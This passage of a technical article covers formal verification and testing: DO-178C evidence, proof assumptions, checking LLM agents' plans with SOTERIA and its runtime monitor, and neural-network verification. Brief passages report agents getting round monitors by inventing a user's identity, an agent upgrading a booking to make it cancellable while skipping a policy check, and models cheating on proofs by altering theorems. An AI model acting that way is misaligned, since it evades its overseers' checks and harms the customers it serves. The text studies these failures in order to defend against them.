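| The set of requirements is complete | The requirements specify the gain at and below the stall speed |
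| There are no unintended data flows | The gain depends only on the limit and the two speeds |
| There is no extraneous code | Every part of the function serves a requirement |

For the second row, the team has to show that the requirements cover every input condition, including equal speeds, which addresses the gap that MC/DC left in the division example. A reviewer still has to judge whether the specified response is right.

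Airbus adopted these methods early as a cost-effective alternative to some of its testing. It also uses formal analysis to calculate a program's maximum running time and stack memory use. For NASA, Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a two-channel flight guidance system. Their case studies illustrate what evidence a team could submit for DO-178C's verification objectives. They were not a complete certification effort, so they do not establish how much testing a real project would save.

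Proof cannot replace every test, because the team still has to run the finished program on the target hardware. In the earlier example of a failed output circuit, a proof could show that the software orders a shutdown after every mismatch in flight, but not that the real circuit reports a mismatch, that the order reaches the hardware or that the installed program is the one the team analysed. An analysis of execution time can help show that the response meets the 20-millisecond limit, but it relies on a model of the processor, so the team should also measure the response on the real one.

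### How a verified program can still fail

A proof holds only under its assumptions, and those about a program's environment are the hardest to make complete. For example, when a program changed a block twice before it was written to disk, FiSC kept only the newer version, although a real disk might have written the older one before the crash. eXplode kept both versions because keeping only one had hidden errors. In the HDFS example, a proof that assumed honest clients could have succeeded for the master's handler, but a client with broken memory would still have caused the handler to give up good data.

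A model can be made more complete by basing it on what an interface permits rather than on what the current code does. If a function is documented as able to return an out-of-memory error, the model should let it do so on every call, even if the current version rarely allocates memory. The FiSC researchers recommend this because callers may otherwise not encounter the error until someone changes the function.

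Faults can also lie just outside the verified code. FSCQ is a file system with a computer-checked proof that it recovers correctly from crashes. In 2018, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin reported that it could still lose data that a program had asked it to force onto the disk. The fault was in an optimisation in the unverified code that connected the proved part to the rest of the system. The proof was correct, but a user who had read only that the file system was verified would not have expected the loss. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of the unverified parts and check that the tests concentrate on them.

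A specification can be wrong or too weak to expose a bug. Hifitime, a Rust time library used in some aerospace software, had Kani proofs that its code would not halt with an error. When developers added contracts that described the correct results, Kani found a sign error in a function that converts a duration to nanoseconds. The earlier proofs had missed it because a wrong sign does not halt the program.

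Some failures are hard to express as properties of a single program. Brooker and Desai describe systems that stay overloaded after the cause is gone, often because every client keeps retrying. Proving one client's retry code correct would not reveal this problem, so Amazon increasingly uses simulation to study such cases.

Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous, because they make every proof succeed. If a tester tells the tool to consider only inputs where the speed is both above and below the stall speed, no check can fail, because no such inputs exist. Testers can guard against this by adding a check that must fail, such as `assert false`, at the end of the harness. If the tool still reports success, none of the inputs it considered reach that line.

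A limit that is too low has a similar effect if the tool doesn't report it. An unwinding assertion would detect a loop that can run more times than the tester allowed, but not a model with too few files, clients or machines. The FFmpeg flaw needs 65,536 slices in one frame, so a model with at most 1,000 slices would pass every check. The tester should look for sizes at which the program behaves differently, such as the capacity of a counter or table, and either include them in the model or prove that the result does not depend on size.

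The tool may also be wrong. Formal tools generally need qualification, as coverage tools do, but according to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, they had rarely undergone it when the agency began studying the question in 2014. A team can gain some confidence in a tool by planting known faults. For example, if the team changes `speed > stall` to `speed >= stall` in the gain function's contract, the proof should fail, with `speed` equal to `stall` in the counterexample.

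## Checking the contingency branches of AI-generated plans

Some software follows a plan that an AI system wrote moments earlier. For example, an airline's customer service agent may be a language model that decides which tools (other programs, such as the booking database) to call. Like ordinary code, its plan needs branches for rare cases, such as when the passenger has already flown or the database does not respond.

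Engineers can analyse a plan like a program if its steps, guards and end states are explicit. A guard is a condition that must hold for the plan to take a given branch, so the next step depends on what the agent observes. A free-text plan such as "look up the reservation and cancel it if it is recent enough" is too vague to check, because it doesn't define "recent enough" or specify what to do with an older reservation. A person or another program first has to translate it into a precise form, and the translation can be wrong.

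### NASA's Remote Agent

In May 1999, an AI system called the Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Its planner wrote plans, its executive carried them out, and a third component diagnosed failures and suggested recovery actions. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how they model checked part of the executive two years before the flight and found an error similar to one that later stopped the executive in space.

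For the first check, in April and May 1997, the team spent about 12 person-weeks writing a 500-line model of some 3,000 lines of Lisp, and about a week checking it. Each search covered up to 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds. The team found five errors. One only wasted time, but the other four arose when concurrent tasks interleaved in unexpected ways, and the developers thought testing would probably have missed those four.

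One of the four was in recovery code. A task on the spacecraft locks any property it depends on, such as a camera being switched on. If the property fails, a monitoring routine interrupts the task, which should release its locks before it ends. The programmers had protected all of the task's code against interruption except the lines that released the locks, so a task interrupted there ended without releasing them.

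Another error was in the monitoring routine. Code with the same fault, simplified here, later flew on the probe:

```
repeat:
    if no event has arrived since the last check:
        wait for an event
    record the number of events so far
    signal the other task
```

If an event arrives after a task has checked for one but before it starts to wait, the task misses the event and goes to sleep. In flight, the other task was in turn waiting for a signal from this one, so neither could continue.

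The deadlock occurred about 20 hours into the experiment, when the Remote Agent had met 70% of its objectives. More than 300 hours of system testing had never produced the timing that triggered it. The 1997 check had missed the error because the error was in a different subsystem, in code that the developers wrote after the check ended. Engineers found the cause the same day and completed the remaining objectives that Friday with a new six-hour scenario. They also wrote a patch, but the mission team decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the problem was very unlikely to recur.

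Havelund's group then tried to find the error without being told where it was. On Friday some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and by Sunday morning the others had a model in which the checker found the deadlock. The experiment is weaker evidence for model checking because members of both subgroups had recognised the pattern from 1997.

The plan itself was not at fault in 1999. A proof about a plan doesn't cover the software that carries it out, so that software needs its own verification.

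### A plan for cancelling a reservation

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, apply deductive verification to the plans of language-model agents. The model has to write its plan in a small programming language, in which each state makes at most one tool call and then moves to another state. Here is one of their examples in simplified form:

```
LOOKUP:       reservation = get_reservation(id)
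              go to CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hours = hours_since(reservation.booked)
              go to CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hours <= 24: go to DO_CANCEL
              otherwise: go to NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel_reservation(id)
              go to DONE
```

The plan ends at DONE or NOT_PERMITTED. The example uses two of the airline's rules. The agent may cancel a reservation only if the passenger booked it within the past 24 hours, and it must first confirm that the passenger has not flown any part of it. The plan follows the first rule but not the second.

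Each tool has a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. Starting from the plan's inputs, the verifier works out which facts must hold on arrival at each state:

| State | Facts that hold on arrival |
|---|---|
| LOOKUP | The agent has a valid reservation number |
| CHECK_AGE | Also, `reservation` is the record for that number |
| CHECK_RULES | Also, `hours` is the time since booking |
| DO_CANCEL | Also, `hours` is at most 24 |
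| NOT_PERMITTED | As for CHECK_RULES, and `hours` is more than 24 |

A tool call adds its postcondition to the facts, and a branch adds its guard. If several routes lead to the same state, the verifier joins their facts with *or*, so it doesn't have to follow every path separately.

Let Σ(s) stand for the facts at state s, and let g₁ to gₙ be the guards on the branches that leave it. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks the following:

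| Check | What must be true | A plan that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each state is reachable | Some values satisfy Σ(s) | After DO_CANCEL, a branch for `hours > 48` |
| Some guard always holds | Σ(s) implies g₁ or g₂ or … gₙ | Guards of `hours < 24` and `hours > 24`, which leave the agent stuck at exactly 24 |
| Each tool's precondition holds | Σ(s) and the guard together imply the precondition | A refund that might be negative, if the refund tool requires a positive amount |
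| Every path obeys policy | Each rule holds at every end state | Cancelling without the flown-status check |

If cancelling requires only a valid reservation number, the example plan passes the first three checks. It fails the last, because the second rule has this formal version:

∀ c: cancel. ∃ d: no_flown. d ≺ c ∧ d.id = c.id ∧ d.result = true

In words, every call c that cancels a reservation must come after a call d that checked the same reservation and confirmed that the passenger had not flown. To test such rules, the verifier adds an imaginary log of the tool calls to the plan. When the plan reaches DONE, the log contains one cancellation and no flown-status check, so the rule is false. Before the agent has called any tool, the verifier rejects the plan and reports which rule failed. The model then tries to repair the plan.

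The repair needs two new states between LOOKUP and CHECK_AGE:

```
CHECK_FLOWN:   unflown = no_flown(id)
               go to FLOWN_RESULT
FLOWN_RESULT:  if unflown: go to CHECK_AGE
               otherwise: go to NOT_PERMITTED
```

Adding the call without the guard would not be enough. The result could be false, and the rule requires it to be true.

The verifier also checks the rules at end states where the agent gives up. This matters for contingency branches, because a plan that stops early can leave work half finished. For example, if the policy required a refund after every cancellation, a plan that could stop after the cancellation but before the refund would fail.

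### What happens when a tool call fails

The proof assumes that every tool satisfies its contract. In the plan above, `cancel_reservation` always cancels the reservation, and the plan has no branch for a database outage. Only the rules for running the plan cover failed calls. If a call ends in an error such as a network timeout, the system reports the error to the language model, which stays at the same state and tries again. If a tool returns a result that violates its contract, the system stops.

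The published retry rule sets no limit on the number of attempts, although the experiments allowed at most 100 steps per task. The rule also doesn't handle a call that never returns, unless something else imposes a time limit. Even then, a timeout leaves it unclear whether the call took effect, because the database may have cancelled the reservation just before the connection failed. Repeating a payment could therefore charge the passenger twice, though repeating a cancellation is probably harmless.

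A team could include these failures in the proof by listing them as possible results in the contracts. Suppose the contract for `cancel_reservation` allowed three results: cancelled, refused and no answer. A plan that went straight to DONE would then violate its stated condition that the reservation is cancelled at that point. A plan with branches for only "cancelled" and "refused" would fail the guard check, with "no answer" as the counterexample. The model would have to add a branch, perhaps one that looks the reservation up again and refers the case to a person if the reservation's status is still unclear. SOTERIA rejects plans with loops, so each retry would need its own state. He et al. did not test such contracts.

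### SOTERIA's runtime monitor

The language model carrying out a plan may depart from it, even if the plan has been fully verified. SOTERIA therefore includes a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks each proposed tool call, together with the record of earlier calls, against the same policy rules and blocks any call that would break one. If the model tries to cancel before checking the flown status, the monitor blocks the cancellation and responds with the call that must come first.

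Monitoring alone may not achieve much. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites an experiment in which enforcement blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they often found another unsafe route, such as inventing a user's identity to get past a check. This is a single study, but the same problem is plausible wherever an agent is told only what it may not do.

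A verified plan also gives the agent a permitted way to continue. It can include actions the agent must take later, which a monitor can't enforce by blocking. In some of the test tasks, for example, the agent had to read each file back after writing it. The verifier can reject any plan that omits this step.

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, and 43 that involved files, documents and a command line. The agents broke no rule in any task, which is 100% conformance. The alternatives, which included an unguarded agent and three other kinds of safeguard, reached at most 93%. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, were:

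| Tasks | Unguarded agent, completed with or without violations | Best alternative, completed without violations | SOTERIA, completed without violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

SOTERIA made the agent safer and more useful on the airline and shop tasks. The guarded agent completed fewer file tasks than the unguarded agent, but it completed more of them without a violation.

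Most of the improvement in conformance came from the monitor. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini had 74% conformance with an unverified plan and 80% once the system verified its plans and built them from prepared parts. Adding the monitor raised this to 100%. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash were 54%, 58% and 100%. The design nearly guarantees a perfect score, because the monitor enforces the same rules the researchers used to count violations.

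SOTERIA's benefit to task completion is less certain than its conformance. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and three planner retries instead of eight, SOTERIA completed an average of 50.8% of tasks without violations. The best alternative completed 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

A language model derived the rules from the written policies. The researchers then validated them by hand, going through each policy clause by clause to confirm that every enforceable rule about changing data had a formal version. This process took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced 98 rules. The researchers still had to correct some rules and add missing ones while auditing the results.

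The published list may still have a gap. Its cancellation rule accepts any passenger with insurance, but a sample plan in the same paper also requires the reason for cancelling to be health or weather. If the airline's policy contains that restriction, an agent could break it and still score 100%.

A case from the unguarded airline agent shows why the rules need this care. A passenger asked to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. The benchmark awarded full marks because both reservations ended up cancelled, but the researchers' rules detected that the agent had not checked whether the flights had already been flown.

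### Translating free-text plans

SOTERIA makes the model write its plan in a formal language from the start, which avoids errors from translating the plan later. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) started with plans in ordinary English. A language model translated each plan into a Kripke structure, a set of states with the transitions between them and the facts that hold in each state. It also wrote the goal in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, such as "the goal is eventually true". The model checker NuSMV then searched for a way the plan could miss its goal.

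The researchers compared the verdicts with known answers from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems, and also asked the same language models directly whether each plan was valid:

| Model and method | Correct verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, translation and model checking | 95.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, translation and model checking | 52.1% | 34.6% |
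| GPT-4o, asked directly | 80.4% | 0% |

The percentages of correct verdicts leave out the cases with no verdict, most of which came from translations that NuSMV could not read. If these cases count as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with model checking falls to about 89%.

Both models did better without the formal step. The usual reason to prefer model checking to a language model's opinion is its guarantee, which here applies only to the translation of the plan. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5's translation passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. The plans were also fixed sequences of actions, so the results don't show how well the method would handle contingency branches.

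Dantas and colleagues consider translation the main bottleneck in the field. They cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for describing them. A planner could read 96.1% of the translations, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original. The best specially trained model preserved the meaning in 34.2% of cases. Newer models probably do better, but there is still reason for caution, because a checker doesn't detect translations that are readable but wrong.

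A reviewer can test a translation much as they would test a proof. Deleting a necessary step from the English plan should make the translated version fail. The reviewer can also ask for a few complete runs of the translated plan and compare them with the English plan.

### Planners that come with a proof

A team can prove that the program that writes the plans always produces a correct one, instead of checking each plan. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol write such planners and their proofs in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. A small trusted component of Lean checks every proof.

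In one of their planning domains, Spanner, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, picks up spanners on the way and uses them to tighten nuts at the gate. Each spanner works only once. A conventional test would try the planner on a sample of paths, spanners and nuts. The theorem covers every case:

for every valid starting state and goal, each action in the plan is possible when its turn comes, and the last one leaves the goal satisfied

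The user has to define "valid". For Spanner, the constraints require at least as many spanners as nuts and a path without loops, among other things. If the constraints excluded a situation that occurs in practice, the proof would still succeed but would not cover that situation.

GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a planner for each of the 13 domains and a complete proof for 12. In the other domain, Transport, the planner solved every test problem, but the model could not prove that it always would. The model completed seven of the proofs by attempting the whole proof a few times. The other five were too complex for that, so it first wrote an outline and then proved it piece by piece, in 11 to 45 exchanges. Writing a planner and its proof took 9 to 54 minutes.

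Language models sometimes get a proof accepted by cheating, for example by changing the theorem to an easier one. The researchers therefore confirmed that the final theorem matched the original exactly and that its proof used only Lean's standard axioms. They also banned custom notation, which could have changed the theorem's meaning, and rechecked the complete proof from scratch with a separate checker.

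These proofs assume that every action has its intended effect. Suppose a Spanner problem has exactly as many spanners as nuts, and one spanner breaks before its nut is tight. The man has no spare and can't go back because the path is one-way. The planner has no contingency branch for this because spanners never break early in the model. To tolerate k such failures, the user would have to require k extra spanners and include failed attempts in the action descriptions.

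| | He and colleagues | Ramani and colleagues | Stein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool checks | Each new plan | A translation of each plan | The program that writes the plans |
| What people supply | Validated rules and tool contracts | An example translation | The domain, its constraints and some facts that always hold |
| Main result | No rule broken in 207 tasks, with a runtime monitor | 95.9% correct verdicts with GPT-5 | Proofs for 12 of 13 domains |
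| Actions that fail | Retried at runtime, absent from the proof | Not modelled | Not modelled |

Proving the planner itself correct is most attractive where the world is simple enough to describe completely, because the proof is needed only once. Airline customers make less predictable requests, so checking each plan is more realistic for an airline. None of the three proofs covers what happens when an action fails, which is when a plan most needs its contingency branches.

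### How large a plan the methods can handle

According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. A long programming task may involve hundreds. They warn that much of the evidence is weak, and they give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

The limit depends on what the tool checks. The survey also describes AgentProof, which checks the fixed workflow diagrams that developers draw for their agents. It can check a diagram with 5,000 steps in under a second because it examines how the steps connect and in what order they can occur. In a sample of 18 workflows, it found that 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval for certain actions. But it needs the whole diagram in advance, and many agents choose their next step only after seeing the result of the last one.

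Dividing a plan into parts makes the richer checks more practical. SOTERIA keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding. A larger plan can call a sub-plan as if it were a tool, and the verifier uses only the sub-plan's contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans reduced the typical plan from 11 states to 8. The system fully verified 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

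### Counting coverage for a plan

A proof about a plan assumes that the tools satisfy their contracts and that the agent follows the plan. Testers can check both assumptions by running the plan against a copy of the real system, but they also need to know how much of the plan those runs exercised. The measures proposed below, which are not an established standard, adapt structural coverage and fault injection to plans.

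| What to count | Items in the repaired cancellation plan | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each guard taken both ways | Passenger has or hasn't flown; booking is or isn't within 24 hours | 3 |
| Each step failed once | The lookup, the flown-status check, the time calculation and the cancellation | 4 |
| Each replanning point entered once | The passenger changes the request after the lookup | 1 |

Three runs test the guards. The first uses an unflown reservation booked 12 hours ago, the second uses one booked 26 hours ago, and the third uses a partly flown reservation. The whole plan needs eight runs. As with the word processor that saved a document, the tester should check the outcome of each failed step and whether the agent noticed the failure.

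Some guards combine several conditions. The airline's full policy allows cancellation if the passenger booked within 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class or the passenger has insurance. Two runs would cover both outcomes of this guard, but MC/DC needs five, one with each condition true on its own and one with none true.

Like code coverage, guard coverage can't reveal a missing branch. The original faulty plan has a single guard, so two runs would give it a perfect score even though it never checks whether the passenger has flown. Making each step fail once would expose a plan with no response to a database timeout, which guard coverage would miss. Neither measure can replace the check against policy.

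Dantas and colleagues use "coverage" for the proportion of safety properties that a method can specify and check, and they found no benchmark that measures this together with running cost and safe task completion. The SOTERIA study's clause-by-clause review measures coverage of the written policy. Both are useful, but they measure how complete the rules are, not which of a plan's branches have run.

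### A new plan for every task

A conventional program may run for years after it is tested, which spreads the effort of testing over millions of runs, but an agent may use a plan once and discard it. If an airline's agent wrote a new plan for each of 10,000 requests a day and each plan needed eight test runs, the airline would have to make 80,000 test runs a day, and every passenger would have to wait for the tests to finish.

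An automatic check suits this situation better. SOTERIA's median planning time per conversation turn was 0.4 to 2.7 seconds, depending on the model. Because the agent writes a new plan at every turn, the airline and shop tasks cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as with an unguarded agent. The file tasks needed only one plan each and cost less than without SOTERIA, because the agent wasted fewer steps.

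Testing still makes sense for the parts that stay the same. A team can run the coverage tests above on each sub-plan in the library, on the tools and on the monitor, and repeat them only when one of those parts changes. The automatic check then needs to cover only how the new plan combines the parts.

The earlier proof no longer applies after replanning, because it covered steps that are no longer in the plan. The new plan also starts from a different situation. If the agent has already cancelled a reservation and then replans when the refund fails, the new plan must not assume that the reservation is still active. The verifier therefore needs a record of what has happened so far as well as the new plan.

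SOTERIA's static check starts each plan with an empty log. Suppose the policy allowed one compensation payment per passenger. Two successive plans could each contain one payment and pass the check, although together they would break the rule. The runtime monitor records the calls already made, so it could block the second payment, but only after the agent had started a plan it could not finish.

An agent often replans because something unusual has happened, so the new plan is itself a rare branch that nobody could have tested in advance. An assessor should ask what the agent does if the new plan fails its check. By default, SOTERIA continues with the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor. It also has a strict mode, which He and colleagues recommend for high-stakes work, that runs only fully verified plans and allows no deviation from them. This mode is less flexible, since it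 would block a harmless request to look up a second reservation. It also needs a safe way to stop when no plan passes, which the team must design and test before the agent goes into service.

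## Testing and verifying learned components

Someone has to write each branch of a program or plan, so a tester can list the branches and count those that have run. A neural network has no such branches to list, because it applies the same arithmetic to every input, including emergencies, using numbers learned in training.

A typical network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. Engineers call this rule ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. The program that runs a trained network can be very short:

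```
for each layer except the last:
    x = weights[layer] * x + bias[layer]
    x = max(x, 0)
return weights[last] * x + bias[last]
```

A single input runs every line of the learned component's code. The only decision is whether to leave the loop, and one run produces both outcomes, so the same test also achieves full MC/DC. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would not change these coverage scores.

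Different inputs turn on different units. The ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to prevent aircraft from colliding, have 300 units each, so there are up to 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Geometry lowers this limit to about 2 × 10^38. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units, and 50 flat boundaries can divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Each layer can divide every existing piece again, so the limit for six layers is 2,369,936^6. Each pattern applies its own linear formula to the inputs, much as each path through a program performs its own calculation, and no team can test every pattern.

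### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test, instead of line coverage. On three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images gave neuron coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. *DeepXplore* concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure of thoroughness than line coverage, which hardly distinguishes one set of inputs from another.

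Later variants measure how strongly each unit responds. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides the range of values seen in training into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Another, neuron boundary coverage, counts values outside that range. The second measure is probably the closest equivalent to counting rare branches, although an unusual value in the network does not necessarily come from an unusual real-world event.

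Plain neuron coverage can be very easy to achieve. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a few inputs from the training data can be enough for 100%. They proposed stricter measures modelled on MC/DC, the closest of which is sign-sign coverage. It treats a unit as a decision and the units in the layer before it as its conditions. To cover a pair, the tester needs two inputs between which

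- the condition unit switches on or off,
- no other unit in its layer switches, and
- the decision unit switches too.

Suppose a small network reads two smoke detectors, x and y, and should raise an alarm if either reading is high. It has two hidden units, A = max(0, x − 1) and B = max(0, y − 1), and raises the alarm if A + B − 0.5 is positive.

| x, y | A | B | A + B − 0.5 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
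| 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | on |
| 2, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | on |
| 0, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | on |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | off |
| 1.2, 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | off |

With a threshold of zero, the test in the top row gives 100% neuron coverage by itself. Sign-sign coverage needs three tests. The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 0) isolate A, and (0, 2) and (0, 0) isolate B, as in MC/DC for the decision (A or B).

The analogy fails in the bottom row, where both units are on, as in the top row, but the alarm stays off. The truth values of a program's conditions determine the decision, but a network's result also depends on how large the values are, so a test suite can cover every pair and still miss the case of two moderately high readings. Sun and colleagues therefore added three measures that account for the size of a change. The work also grows quickly, since an ACAS Xu network has 12,500 pairs between its hidden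 layers alone.

### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Sun and colleagues supported their measures by showing that tests generated to satisfy them exposed adversarial examples, pairs of inputs that look the same to a person but to which the network gives contradictory answers. One of their methods was a form of concolic testing. Part of the network becomes linear when the on-off pattern of its units is fixed, so a solver can find the smallest change to the original input that switches the chosen unit.

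That success has another possible explanation, because attackers also find adversarial examples by looking for the smallest change that alters a result. Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that the reported faults probably came from the adversarial search and not from the high coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues deliberately generated tests with higher neuron coverage. These tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured some output classes over others.

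Other researchers compared coverage with results directly. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two were only weakly related. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and measured sign-sign coverage on an image classifier. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. This experiment was small, with one network and one kind of attack, but its result agreed with the study's findings for five other coverage measures.

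The idea is still popular. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) expected such criteria to become part of certification, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) again applied them to image recognition. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes their use on language models as still largely unexplored.

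In a language model, a unit produces a value for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the classic definition counts the unit as covered if any of those values exceeds the threshold. A tester could therefore raise the coverage score by using longer texts that contain no new situation. For example, if a unit exceeded the threshold on 1% of tokens and tokens were independent, a 500-token text would cover the unit with a probability of 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%.

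Neuron coverage may still help a team notice that its test data don't activate part of a network. But none of this evidence justifies using a neuron coverage percentage as an acceptance criterion, the way DO-178C uses MC/DC.

### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification avoids the question of which inputs to test by covering a whole region of them. The team specifies a set of inputs X and a set of unacceptable outputs S, and the tool tries to prove that

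for every x in X, the network's output is not in S

This is a contract, with X as the precondition and "not in S" as the postcondition. The tool can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially more time as the network grows. Most tools for large networks therefore sometimes return no answer.

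Many of them work by bound propagation, a form of abstract interpretation that pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. Take a tiny network with one input and the output

score = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) + 0.5

and suppose that the score must be positive for every x from 0 to 2. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. Subtracting the ranges puts the score between −0.5 and 2.5, so the tool can't prove the property. It has treated the two units as independent, although both depend on x.

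One remedy is to split the region. For x from 0 to 1, the second unit is always zero and the score is at least 0.5. For x from 1 to 2, the first unit is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so the score is again at least 0.5. Together, these two bounds prove the property. This method is called branch and bound, and a difficult case may require millions of splits.

The other remedy is to remember how the values are related. A zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a good compromise between speed and precision, writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. Here x = 1 + e, where e lies between −1 and 1. The first unit is always on, so its value is exactly 1 + e. The second can be on or off, so the tool encloses it between two parallel lines:

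0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25f, where f also lies between −1 and 1

The score is then 1.25 + 0.5e − 0.25f, which is never below 0.5. The two occurrences of e partly cancel, so the tool proves the property without splitting anything.

The enclosure includes some values that the real network never produces, which can cause false alarms. A proof is still valid because if the larger set satisfies the property, so does the network (*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, 2026).

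### ACAS Xu and the 2026 competition

The ACAS Xu networks have become the standard example because their inputs have a physical meaning, describing the two aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds. Each of the five outputs is a score for one advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One well-known property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

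There are ten such properties, which give 186 problems across the 45 networks. Early attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

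Some of those 47 may not be dangerous faults. Each network handles a different combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. An aircraft may not need to turn for an intruder straight ahead if the intruder will remain at a safe altitude for another minute, so a property applied to all 45 networks may be too strict for some of them. An engineer has to examine each counterexample and decide whether to change the network or the property.

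The competition's other results give an idea of the sizes that tools can now handle:

| Networks | Parameters (weights and biases) | What varies | Best confirmed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 inputs, over wide ranges | 186 of 186 solved |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 inputs, over the whole state space | 12 of 12 solved |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Slight changes to one image | 160 of 200 solved |
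| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528, slightly | 18 of 18 proved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight changes to one image | 123 of 200 proved |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Tools handled all 18 problems on the largest network, VGG16, but not all those on networks a thousand times smaller. VGG16 uses simple operations, whereas transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply values together in ways that are harder to bound. The kind of property matters just as much, because a proof about a safety certificate has to cover every state within the stated limits and not just tiny changes to a single photograph, as with VGG16.

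The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it over two months.

### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, the winner had one, and Vibecheck had none. This is a good record for a program that an AI wrote, but test results don't prove that Vibecheck is sound.

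The transformer problems show how an error could escape notice. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200, compared with 123 for the winner. No tool found a counterexample, but that is weak support for ACT's result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the report on the previous year's contest, explains that the designers had removed images for which an attack succeeded, so the set may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the 2026 competition. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a proof that a separate program can check.

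Rounding is another source of error. Many tools analyse a network using exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. This made even counterexamples awkward for the organisers to judge, because an input very close to the limit can violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. A team that relies on a proof should therefore check whether it covers the arithmetic of the target hardware, just as DO-178C calls for checking whether a proof about source code holds for the object code.

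Formal verification is still mostly infeasible for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, predicts the same next word when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. It certified 40% of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002. For this result, the researchers doubled their error estimates because a smaller safety factor had let some wrong certificates through. Doubling the estimates produced no errors in 450 checks, but no theorem guarantees that it is always enough.

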